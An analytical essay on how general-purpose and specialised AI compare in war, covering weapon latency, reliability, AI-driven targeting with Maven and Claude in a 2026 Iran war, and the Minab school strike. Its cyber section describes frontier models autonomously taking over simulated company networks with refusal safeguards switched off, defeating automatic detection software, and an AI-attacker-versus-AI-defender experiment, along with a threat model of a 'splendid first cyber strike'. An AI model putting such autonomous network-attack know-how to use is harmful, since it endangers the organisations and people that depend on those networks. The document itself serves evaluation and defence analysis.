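Large models are too slow to steer a missile or fly a dogfight. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's active weights from memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights of one byte each, and the chip reads 5 trillion bytes a second. Each token then takes at least 0.02 seconds, so a ten-token command takes at least 0.2 seconds. Generating 1,000 tokens of reasoning first would add at least 20 seconds.

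Splitting the work among eight chips could at best reduce those 20 seconds to 2.5, during which a jet flying at 300 metres per second covers 750 metres. The jet would also have to carry all eight chips or rely on a radio link that an enemy could jam. A network with a million weights, about the size of those that flew Lockheed Martin's simulated F-16, needs well under a millisecond. Large models are also slow at video games. GPT-6 Astra took 24 hours to finish the puzzle game Portal without help, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*, while most people need only a few hours.

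The usual answer is to divide the work by speed, with a large model setting objectives and small programs carrying them out. How slow the planner can afford to be depends on how quickly the situation changes. Suppose changes that would make an order useless happen at random, once every τ seconds on average. If the order takes L seconds to produce, the chance that it still applies when it arrives is

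e^(−L/τ)

The table uses invented but plausible values of τ.

| What the order concerns | Average time between changes | Order takes 0.02 seconds | Order takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dodging fighter | 1 second | 98% | Almost 0 |
| A moving tank platoon | 5 minutes | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| An artillery battery | 30 minutes | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| A supply depot | 1 day | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

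A planner that takes 20 seconds is useless for following a fighter, but the delay matters very little when it is choosing where to send tanks or which depot to attack. If its plans are even slightly better, they will usually be worth the wait.

Black and Darken tested a small version of this design. A learned "manager" directed three units by choosing one of 49 areas on the map. Each unit then followed a script to head for the area, attack any enemy within range, and fight by fixed rules once it arrived. The manager chose a new area only after all its surviving units had reached the old one. Against the scripted opponent, the combination averaged 490 points, while the program that controlled every unit directly had averaged −603. The manager had far fewer choices to learn about because the scripts handled the fighting.

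The margin varied a good deal. In one of the five training runs, the combination averaged only 13 points. Black and Darken evaluated each manager on the same scenario seed they had used to train it, so the scores do not measure how well it would perform in an unfamiliar battle.

The manager was a small specialised network, so this experiment supports dividing the work by speed but not putting a general intelligence in charge. Nair and Karim used a language model to direct a squad of small trained fighters, but it gave the same order most of the time. A good test would pit a force under a leading general model against an identical force under a specialised planner. If the specialised planner did as well, the general model's breadth would matter only when the war changed in a way nobody had prepared for.

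### Doing it right every time

Armies need systems that succeed consistently as well as often. Google researchers measured both in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

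If the models always failed on the same questions, repeating those questions would not have changed their scores. The drop therefore suggests that they sometimes fail on questions they usually get right, or on slight rewordings of them. Users can't easily predict these failures. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so error rates on everyday tasks should be lower.

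A 3 percent error rate may be acceptable in a draft that an officer will read before using, but a weapon that erred in 3 percent of engagements would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 without a mistake. Running the model three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to about 0.3 percent, provided the errors were independent. They may not be, because a model that misreads a picture once may well misread it again. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in the exam, and recognising a target depends largely on visual perception.

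Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about weapons in February 2026. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved (Amodei, 2026). He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. American forces were already using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, where a person can check its work.

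The Pentagon rejected any exception for autonomous weapons. According to Amodei, it insisted that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. It threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

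The Pentagon's demand was about whether the government or the supplier sets the limits on a weapon. It does not contradict Amodei's judgement about reliability, because a government could insist on the right to put a language model in a weapon and still decide that the model was not ready. Amodei gave no error rates, but his judgement is somewhat more credible because a company seldom gains by telling a large customer that its product is unsuitable for a job. He was judging the general models of early 2026. The Phalanx gun, a specialised system, has been able to choose missiles and fire at them without an order since 1980.

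A general model's inconsistency matters less if the model writes the weapon's software instead of controlling the weapon itself. The finished program can be small and fixed, so an army can test it thousands of times in simulation, as it would a program written by people. Someone other than the model should do the testing, given how badly the coding agents overrated their chess engines. Testing also takes time, and a general system that skipped it to keep up with a fast-moving war would lose much of the dependability that makes specialised systems attractive.

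## General-purpose models attacking defended computer networks

Attacks on computer networks are where general-purpose models have come closest to bearing out the argument for superintelligence. A model that is too slow to fly a dogfight can still break into a company's systems, because those systems change little while the model works. In testimony to the US Senate titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) raised the possibility of an AI so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's defences that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike".

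### Why networks suit the argument

Faster thinking can speed up a network attack far more than an air strike, which is limited by the speed of its aircraft. A network attack consists almost entirely of thinking and sending data, and a command usually crosses a network and returns in milliseconds. Suppose a human team needs 20 hours to break in and spends 12 minutes of that waiting for computers. Thinking then takes up 99 percent of the time, so by Amdahl's law instant thought could make the attack 100 times as fast. For an air strike with 4 minutes of thinking in a 20-minute cycle, the limit was 1.25 times.

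Running another copy of a model also takes only more computing power, whereas another fighter aircraft needs a factory and a pilot. A failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm, and the attacker often learns within seconds whether something worked. Anyone can buy much of the software that armies and companies use, so an attacker can practise on it, as researchers practised on a copy of KataGo.

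### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, measures these abilities with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must take over without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first success, in April 2026. The range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

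Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a cyber range that includes industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model then solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

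AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak route deliberately left for models to find. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network. It announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

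| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

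Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this range, but not that it always does, since a model with a 78 percent chance of success would win twelve in a row about one time in twenty. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, an attacker could try a thousand networks for about $168,000. A 15-hour run is far slower than the instant thought in the calculation above, so for now these models' advantage comes more from low cost and numbers than from speed.

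GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though The Decoder reports that it was strong enough to nearly complete The Last Ones. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Even so, the change from no successes to eleven out of eleven within one company's models is much larger than the gradual gains of earlier years.

### What the test conditions leave open

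AISI switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. They are more relevant to war, because a government with its own model would have no reason to leave them on. Models that anyone can download also have weak safeguards, and The Decoder puts the best of them about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones. AISI cautions that this lag may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability.

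Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no passwords, but a setup error let them reach more internal systems at the start than AISI intended, like an intruder who already had a foothold. The runs are therefore better evidence about spreading through a network than about entering one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately. The range was also small, lacked the latest software updates and had one of Windows's built-in protections turned off. It had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

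The most important omission is that nobody was defending the network. Suppose an attack takes n steps, and defenders have a chance q of noticing and stopping it at each one. The chance that it gets through is

(1 − q)^n

An attack with 32 steps and a 1 percent chance of discovery at each succeeds 72 percent of the time. Success falls to 19 percent if the chance of discovery at each step is 5 percent, and to 3 percent if it is 10 percent. A model that has never had to avoid attention may take many easily detected steps that a careful intruder would skip. But it might learn to avoid them, and AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

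Zero Energy's computers ran software built to recognise and block malicious activity automatically. Two general-purpose models defeated it in every completed run. This is the closest test so far to a direct contest between a general system and a specialised defence, but in a real company people would also respond to the software's alerts.

General-purpose models have not defeated every hardened target. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

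### When AI also defends

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks, one company and one military, ten times each, while another AI agent monitored the network, blocked intruders and locked accounts. The defender had a 30-minute head start, and each session lasted about six hours. Claude broke into the company network all ten times, but every run on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

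The layout of the networks probably explains more of this than the quality of the defence. In an earlier experiment without defenders, an AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over a company network and about 48 for a military one, so five and a half hours would not have been enough for the military network even if it had been undefended. But Balassone and colleagues think extra time would not have helped, because the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating old ones.

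Half the runs used a general model as defender and half used a smaller model specialised in security, made by the lead authors' company. The choice made no difference to which side won. But the results were so lopsided that the experiment could hardly have revealed a moderate difference between the two models. The experiment also used an attacker from February 2026, and nobody has published a run of the Astra models against a live security team.

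### General models and purpose-built tools

General and specialised systems are easier to compare on a narrower task, finding flaws in programs. DARPA held two contests for machines that do this without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the second, describes both. The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016 used simplified programs made for the event, and the entrants relied on purpose-built analysis tools. The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025 used real open-source software of the kind hospitals and energy companies depend on, and allowed language models. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not intervene once their systems had started, and points depended on finding and repairing flaws.

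*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) later ran several systems on 40 flaws from the final.

| System | Kind | Flaws found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 (2026) | Built for this task | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, the contest winner (2025) | Built for this task | 29 |
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 26 |
| FuzzingBrain V1 (2025) | Built for this task | 14 |

A general coding agent came within three flaws of the contest winner, Team Atlanta, and found nearly twice as many as one of the other finalists. The best specialised system found ten more than the general agent. That lead may overstate the specialised system's advantage, because its developers designed it after the contest, when they could study what their first version had missed, while Team Atlanta had to build its system before seeing the flaws.

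The specialised systems also contain language models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the finalists, describes how much their reliance on these models varied. Trail of Bits, which came second, split the work into small pieces and gave them to mid-range models. Theori, which came third, let its models work as independently as possible. The main choice in this field is how much specialised software to build around a general model, rather than whether to use a general or a specialised system.

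Older tools without a language model do much worse. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) compared a leading fuzzer with GONDAR, a system that combines fuzzing with language-model agents. GONDAR confirmed 41 of 54 known flaws and the fuzzer confirmed 8, at about the same cost. Seven of the flaws turned up only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together.

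*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) attributes the advantage to the work people must do before a conventional tool can start. They have to write a rule describing each kind of flaw, and some kinds are very hard to express as rules. An agent can guess where a flaw might be, test the guess and choose its next step from the result. This benefit of breadth depends on guesses being easy to check. FuzzingBrain V2 dismissed 938 of its 1,034 suspected flaws as false alarms. That is harmless in software, where a computer can test each suspected flaw by running the program, but a commander cannot test a thousand plans of attack in the same way.

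### Whether defenders gain over time

A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owners. Those who expect AI to favour defenders point out that a flaw, once fixed, is gone. Let a large program contain N undiscovered flaws. Each month its owners remove a share r of them, and new code adds a more. The number in the next month is

(1 − r) × N + a

and over time it settles at a/r. With 1,000 flaws at the start, 20 percent removed each month and 10 added, about 115 remain after a year, and the total eventually settles at 50. If programmers use AI to write code so quickly that they add 100 flaws a month, it settles at 500 instead. The defenders' gain thus depends on cleaning up old code faster than new code brings in fresh mistakes.

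Defenders are already finding flaws in their own systems. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed over a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. AISI used frontier models on a test copy of its own research platform and within two weeks found a setting that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

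Defenders also need tools as good as the attackers'. If a defender had searched for the 40 contest flaws with Claude Code and repaired everything it found, an attacker with FuzzingBrain V2 would still have found at least ten. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded from AISI's April results that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Defenders of shared software can divide that cost, since one audit of a widely used program protects everyone who installs the fix.

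Installing it is the weak point. Suppose half of the systems that still need a fix receive it every h days. If attackers take t days to develop a working attack, the share still exposed when they finish is

(1/2)^(t/h)

| Time to develop an attack | Exposed if h is 10 days | Exposed if h is 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.5% | Almost none |
| 7 days | 62% | 9% |
| 1 day | 93% | 71% |

These values of h are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When AI cuts the attackers' time from a month to a day, a patching routine that used to protect most systems protects very few.

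Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, thinks defenders cannot catch up simply by using AI too. He argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that attackers can use AI more freely. An intruder loses little if an AI agent crashes a server by mistake, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its servers could lose access to patient records.

Events so far partly support both sides. In September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar faults that organisations had left unrepaired, and none used a new kind of weakness, so getting organisations to fix flaws was a bigger problem than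 finding them.

Armed forces may be slower still, because they keep ships and aircraft in service for decades and must retest certified weapons software after every change. But far fewer outsiders can obtain that software to study, and much of it runs on equipment that is not connected to the internet.

### What a won network is worth in war

Gaining control of an army's network does not destroy the army, and the damage is limited if people can still work the equipment manually. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. Isolated systems, which Weisiger expects an AGI to have trouble reaching, also limit the damage. Both protections weaken as armies and companies automate, because they lose the staff who know how to run things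 by hand.

The war in Ukraine that began in 2022 is a larger test. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukrainian forces used. Those forces had other links and kept fighting. In December 2023 another attack cut off Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had 24 million customers. Parts of its service were down for days, with no visible effect at the front. Weisiger observes that Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons, yet never came close to disabling Ukrainian society.

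That record covers human hackers, who are limited in number and may need months to prepare one large operation. If an AI could do the same work in a day for a few hundred dollars, it could attack many more targets at once, and attack them again whenever the defenders restored them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Still, results in Ukraine were modest partly because the targets could recover, and cheaper attacks would not remove that ability.

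A "splendid first cyber strike" would also need simultaneous access to many separate systems, so the attacker would have to break into them in advance and stay hidden. If defenders found and closed 5 percent of these footholds each month, 54 percent would remain after a year. A fast attacker could replace the lost ones, but each discovery might alert the defenders to the rest.

Timing largely determines how much an outage matters. If an air defence network goes down for six hours, an enemy with a hundred aircraft ready can destroy radars and launchers that will take months to replace. An enemy without aircraft gains almost nothing, and the defenders will probably block the route it used to get in. A superintelligence that controlled only computers would therefore need to achieve a great deal through networks alone, or find an army to exploit the outages it caused.

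Secretly reading an army's messages or corrupting the information its specialised weapons rely on may be worth more than shutting its systems down. An intruder who goes unnoticed can read messages for months, learning where the army's forces are and what they intend to do. Corrupted information could cause weapons to fire on their own side. The crew of the Gettysburg fired at two American jets without knowing that their identification system had accidentally failed. An attacker who could cause such a failure at a chosen moment would turn a dependable air defence against its own side without having to defeat it in combat.

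## AI planning and targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Much of the thinking in a war goes into choosing what to attack, with which weapon and in what order. Someone else has already made these choices when a program breaks into a network or flies a dogfight. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run controlled experiments on how well software does this planning. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces used generative AI in combat on a large scale for the first time. Neither the experiments nor the war pitted a general system against a specialised one, but they show how much AI can speed up planning, how many of its plans are usable, and how much planning faster helps a side win.

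### Human and machine planners

The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, several companies and a team of military programmers spent a week or two writing software for a single planning job. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, worked through simulated problems without the software to provide a human comparison. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, combined three of the jobs.

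| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Usable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide what to do about an object | Not given | 7 times faster | Errors about as common as people's |
| DASH-2, 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | About equal to people's; 70% for one tool |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write a complete plan | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
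| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 1 task in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks | Not given |

In the first experiment, battle managers decided whether to attack, rescue or resupply whatever appeared in the scenario. According to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*, the software produced three times as many valid answers as people did without it.

The second experiment had the widest gap in speed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software wrote each plan 400 times faster than people, but some of its plans would not have worked. It would take an expert to notice the mistakes, which were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, adds that two companies' tools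 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be wrong.

Someone therefore has to check the plans, and checking quickly uses up most of the time saved. Let a person take w seconds to write a plan, a machine m seconds, and a checker c seconds to approve either one. The machine's advantage is then

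(w + c) / (m + c)

In DASH-2, w was 320 seconds and m was 0.8 seconds. A ten-second check would cut the machine's speed advantage from 400 times to about 31 times. A one-minute check would cut it to about 6 times, and a five-minute check to about 2 times. These checking times are invented, but the Air Force measured gains close to the one-minute figure when people and software worked together, sevenfold in DASH-1 and five- or sixfold in MASH.

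DASH-3 produced the best evidence that machines can plan better as well as faster. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took account of risk, fuel, timing and routes, and that evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable. But the typical human result, 48 percent, was compared with the best of several tools, and the best human team may have done much better.

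The organisers had also made the problems hard for people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) describes air specialists who had to protect a drifting warship or investigate a strange radio signal under deliberate time pressure. One was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which people tended to forget or misremember under stress. The developers of the winning tool had reformatted these documents beforehand so that their software could read them. The pressure on people was realistic, because tired staffs do face unfamiliar problems in war, but information about an enemy's plans will not arrive already formatted for software.

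Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's planning model, writing courses of action is one of 13 steps. If all 13 steps took the same amount of time, doing one instantly would make the process only 8 percent faster, and doing three instantly would make it 30 percent faster.

MASH was an attempt to speed up three of the steps. One program recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons for it, and a third added the support the attack would need, such as refuelling. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes software that passed data between programs from different companies. The claim that five or six tasks could be done in the time of one comes from a single battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple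 AI tools*, Ohlund said the early trends resembled those of DASH but that the analysis was still under way.

These tools were specialised in that each did one planning job, though some may have contained language models. The published results don't separate tools with language models from those without, so they don't show which kind plans better. They also measure only whether a plan was workable, which is a lower standard than beating an opponent who is also planning.

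### What Maven does and what Claude added

The American system in the Iran war was the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones and satellites collected far more images than analysts could look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in 2022, one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's commercial satellites.

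Maven begins with computer-vision models, specialised programs that search satellite pictures and drone video for military objects. When a model finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. Maven places these detections on a map with radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Once a user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result from the same screen.

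Much of the time saved comes from collecting data faster rather than thinking faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that staffs used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same people could work 33 times as fast without analysing the data any faster. Cukor's percentages are probably a rough impression, but they suggest that connecting databases saved more time than any improvement in reasoning could have.

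Palantir announced later, in November 2024, that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. According to CSIS, language models let officers query Maven in plain English, help them interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. For example, if a vision model detected trucks at a dozen sites on seven different nights, a language model might find that they all seem to come from the same depot.

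| Job | What does it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in pictures and video | Computer-vision models | Specialised AI |
| Putting all the data on one map | Data-integration software | Conventional software |
| Ranking aircraft and weapons for a target | Recommendation algorithm | Specialised software |
| Answering questions, reading documents, finding patterns over time | Claude | General-purpose AI |
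| Approving the strike | Officers | Human |

Only rough estimates exist of what each part contributes. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* CSIS quotes, that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times faster. Better evidence comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Those exercises took place largely or entirely before Palantir's agreement with Anthropic, so Claude can explain little, if any, of the reduction in staff.

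Accounts of Claude's role in the war differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. The Decoder, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes that Claude picked targets and describes it as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use. All three could be describing the same arrangement, in which specialised detectors and old databases supplied the candidate targets and Claude helped sort them.

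Claude may not have been the only general model involved. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) quotes a court statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, that Elon Musk's Grok had helped to deliver "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in four days. Stanley was supporting the government's effort to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres, so he had a reason to stress Grok's usefulness. CSIS names Anthropic as the only supplier of language models to Maven up to that time, which suggests that Grok was used outside Maven.

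After the dispute that prompted Amodei's statement on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon began replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the replacement was nearly complete. Comparing Maven's results before and after the change would help show how much they depend on the quality of the general model, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published such a comparison.

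Changing the model also makes the system harder to certify. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon could test its older, unchanging AI systems once and rely on the results for years, but developers keep replacing general models. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has required its staff to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find out where a model fails. Kane and Chaudhry also worry that officers will defer to a confident, well-written recommendation with precise coordinates, even when the data behind it is poor.

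### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February. The joint attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 342 a day, or 324 a day after the first day.

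Maven presumably worked as fast in April as it had in February, so the strike rate must have fallen for other reasons. Planners had prepared many of the opening targets before the war, and aircraft and crews cannot keep up a first-day effort for weeks. Kane and Chaudhry mention a claim from Manson's book that Maven has raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. At the average strike rate of the Iran campaign, American forces would have needed about two weeks to hit that many.

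Comparisons with the speed of earlier wars also need care. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry put it at more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the 2003 campaign came anywhere near half the 2026 rate without Maven, the tenfold figure cannot refer to strikes. It more plausibly describes the increase in how many targets a staff of a given size can prepare.

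John Arquilla, a long-time American defence analyst, criticises the strike rate in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026). He estimates that the Americans hit around 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which leaves just under three minutes for each. He adds that the Air Force and the Army want AI to let them hit 1,000 an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each.

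The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that one person reviews every target in turn, day and night. If k people or teams review different targets at the same time, and n targets come up each day, the time available for each one, in minutes, is

1,440 × k / n

| Targets under review at once | 500 targets a day | 1,000 targets an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| 10 | 29 minutes | 36 seconds |
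| 50 | 2.4 hours | 3 minutes |
| 500 | 24 hours | 30 minutes |

Several people usually have to work on each target. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, lists intelligence officers who build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list, a specialist who matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer who advises on the consequences. If each target needs five people working together, a 20-person cell can handle four at once. At 500 targets a day, each would get less than 12 minutes.

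The staff also did some of the work before the war began. Responsible Statecraft, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven proposed hundreds of targets in the run-up to the first attack. Analysts could have studied a fixed building for weeks, much longer than the daily average suggests. They probably had less time than the average suggests for a mobile missile launcher, which may appear without warning and leave within the hour.

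Arquilla's three-minute figure therefore doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, and the Pentagon hasn't released that information. His objection to the goal of 1,000 targets an hour is much stronger. To give each target half an hour, an army would need 500 teams working at once, which would cancel the staff savings that made Maven attractive. An army that kept its targeting staff small would have to let software approve most strikes or have people approve them at a glance.

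A faster staff also runs out of targets sooner. In July, according to sources cited by Axios, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, warned officials in Washington that few targets were left on his Iranian list. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, compares this warning to remarks by the Air Force general Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and by Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, during the war in Afghanistan.

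Suppose a force starts with N targets, strikes s a day and finds a new ones each day. The list lasts

N / (s − a) days

A force that starts with 12,000 targets and adds 50 new ones a day will use up the list in 40 days if it strikes 350 a day, or in 18 or 19 days if it strikes 700. The faster force gains by destroying many targets before the enemy can move or use them. But once the list is empty, neither force can strike more than 50 targets a day, so being able to process 1,000 a day is no advantage over being able to process 50. Either force then needs better ways to find what the enemy has hidden, or a reason to think that hitting other kinds of target would help.

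### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By all accounts most of the dead were children, but the totals differ. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in March that at least 168 people had died, according to UN and Iranian officials, with more than 100 of the victims under 12. Defense One gave 175 that month. Later counts were lower, with Arquilla giving 150 in August and O'Connor 156 in November, both including 120 children.

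The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was once inside the base and was walled off some time between 2013 and 2016. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation also found that it was fenced off in those years, according to The New York Times, as cited by Defense One. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's target databases, apparently missed the change, so planners approved an attack on what their records showed as part of a military base.

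American responsibility is fairly well established, since officials have confirmed it to several news organisations, although by late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. AI's role is much less certain. Maven draws on the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, so it could have carried the old entry onto the target list, but human staff using the same databases could have made the same mistake. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners working without Maven relied on outdated maps and databases.

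Arquilla calls the strike a "man-machine failure", because people had the final decision but nobody checked the old record against recent satellite images. Defense One also concludes that the military was selecting targets faster than it could verify them. O'Connor mentions reports of ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. None of these accounts identifies which part of the system, if any, proposed the school, or shows that Claude processed the record.

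Haste is a less obvious explanation for the strike on the school than it first appears. The school was a fixed building hit on the first day, so planners had probably selected it before the war, and the error had been in the records for about ten years. The planners had longer to decide than the crew of the Vincennes, who had only minutes. Still, even with weeks of warning, a staff preparing more than 1,000 opening targets may have had too little time for each one.

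Tools much simpler than a superior intelligence could have caught this error. A basic rule could have flagged every building whose record was more than five years old, and a specialised vision program could have compared old and new pictures and detected the wall. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre for autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that only copies existing procedures will repeat the error faster.

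The number of mistakes grows with the number of strikes. If one record in 1,000 is wrong and nobody catches it, a staff that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every ten days, and a staff that strikes 1,000 will hit about one a day. To avoid causing more harm per day, a staff that works ten times as fast must make a tenth as many errors per strike. Arquilla reports that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and 10 hospitals in the following weeks, though the causes may have varied and some of the strikes may have been Israeli.

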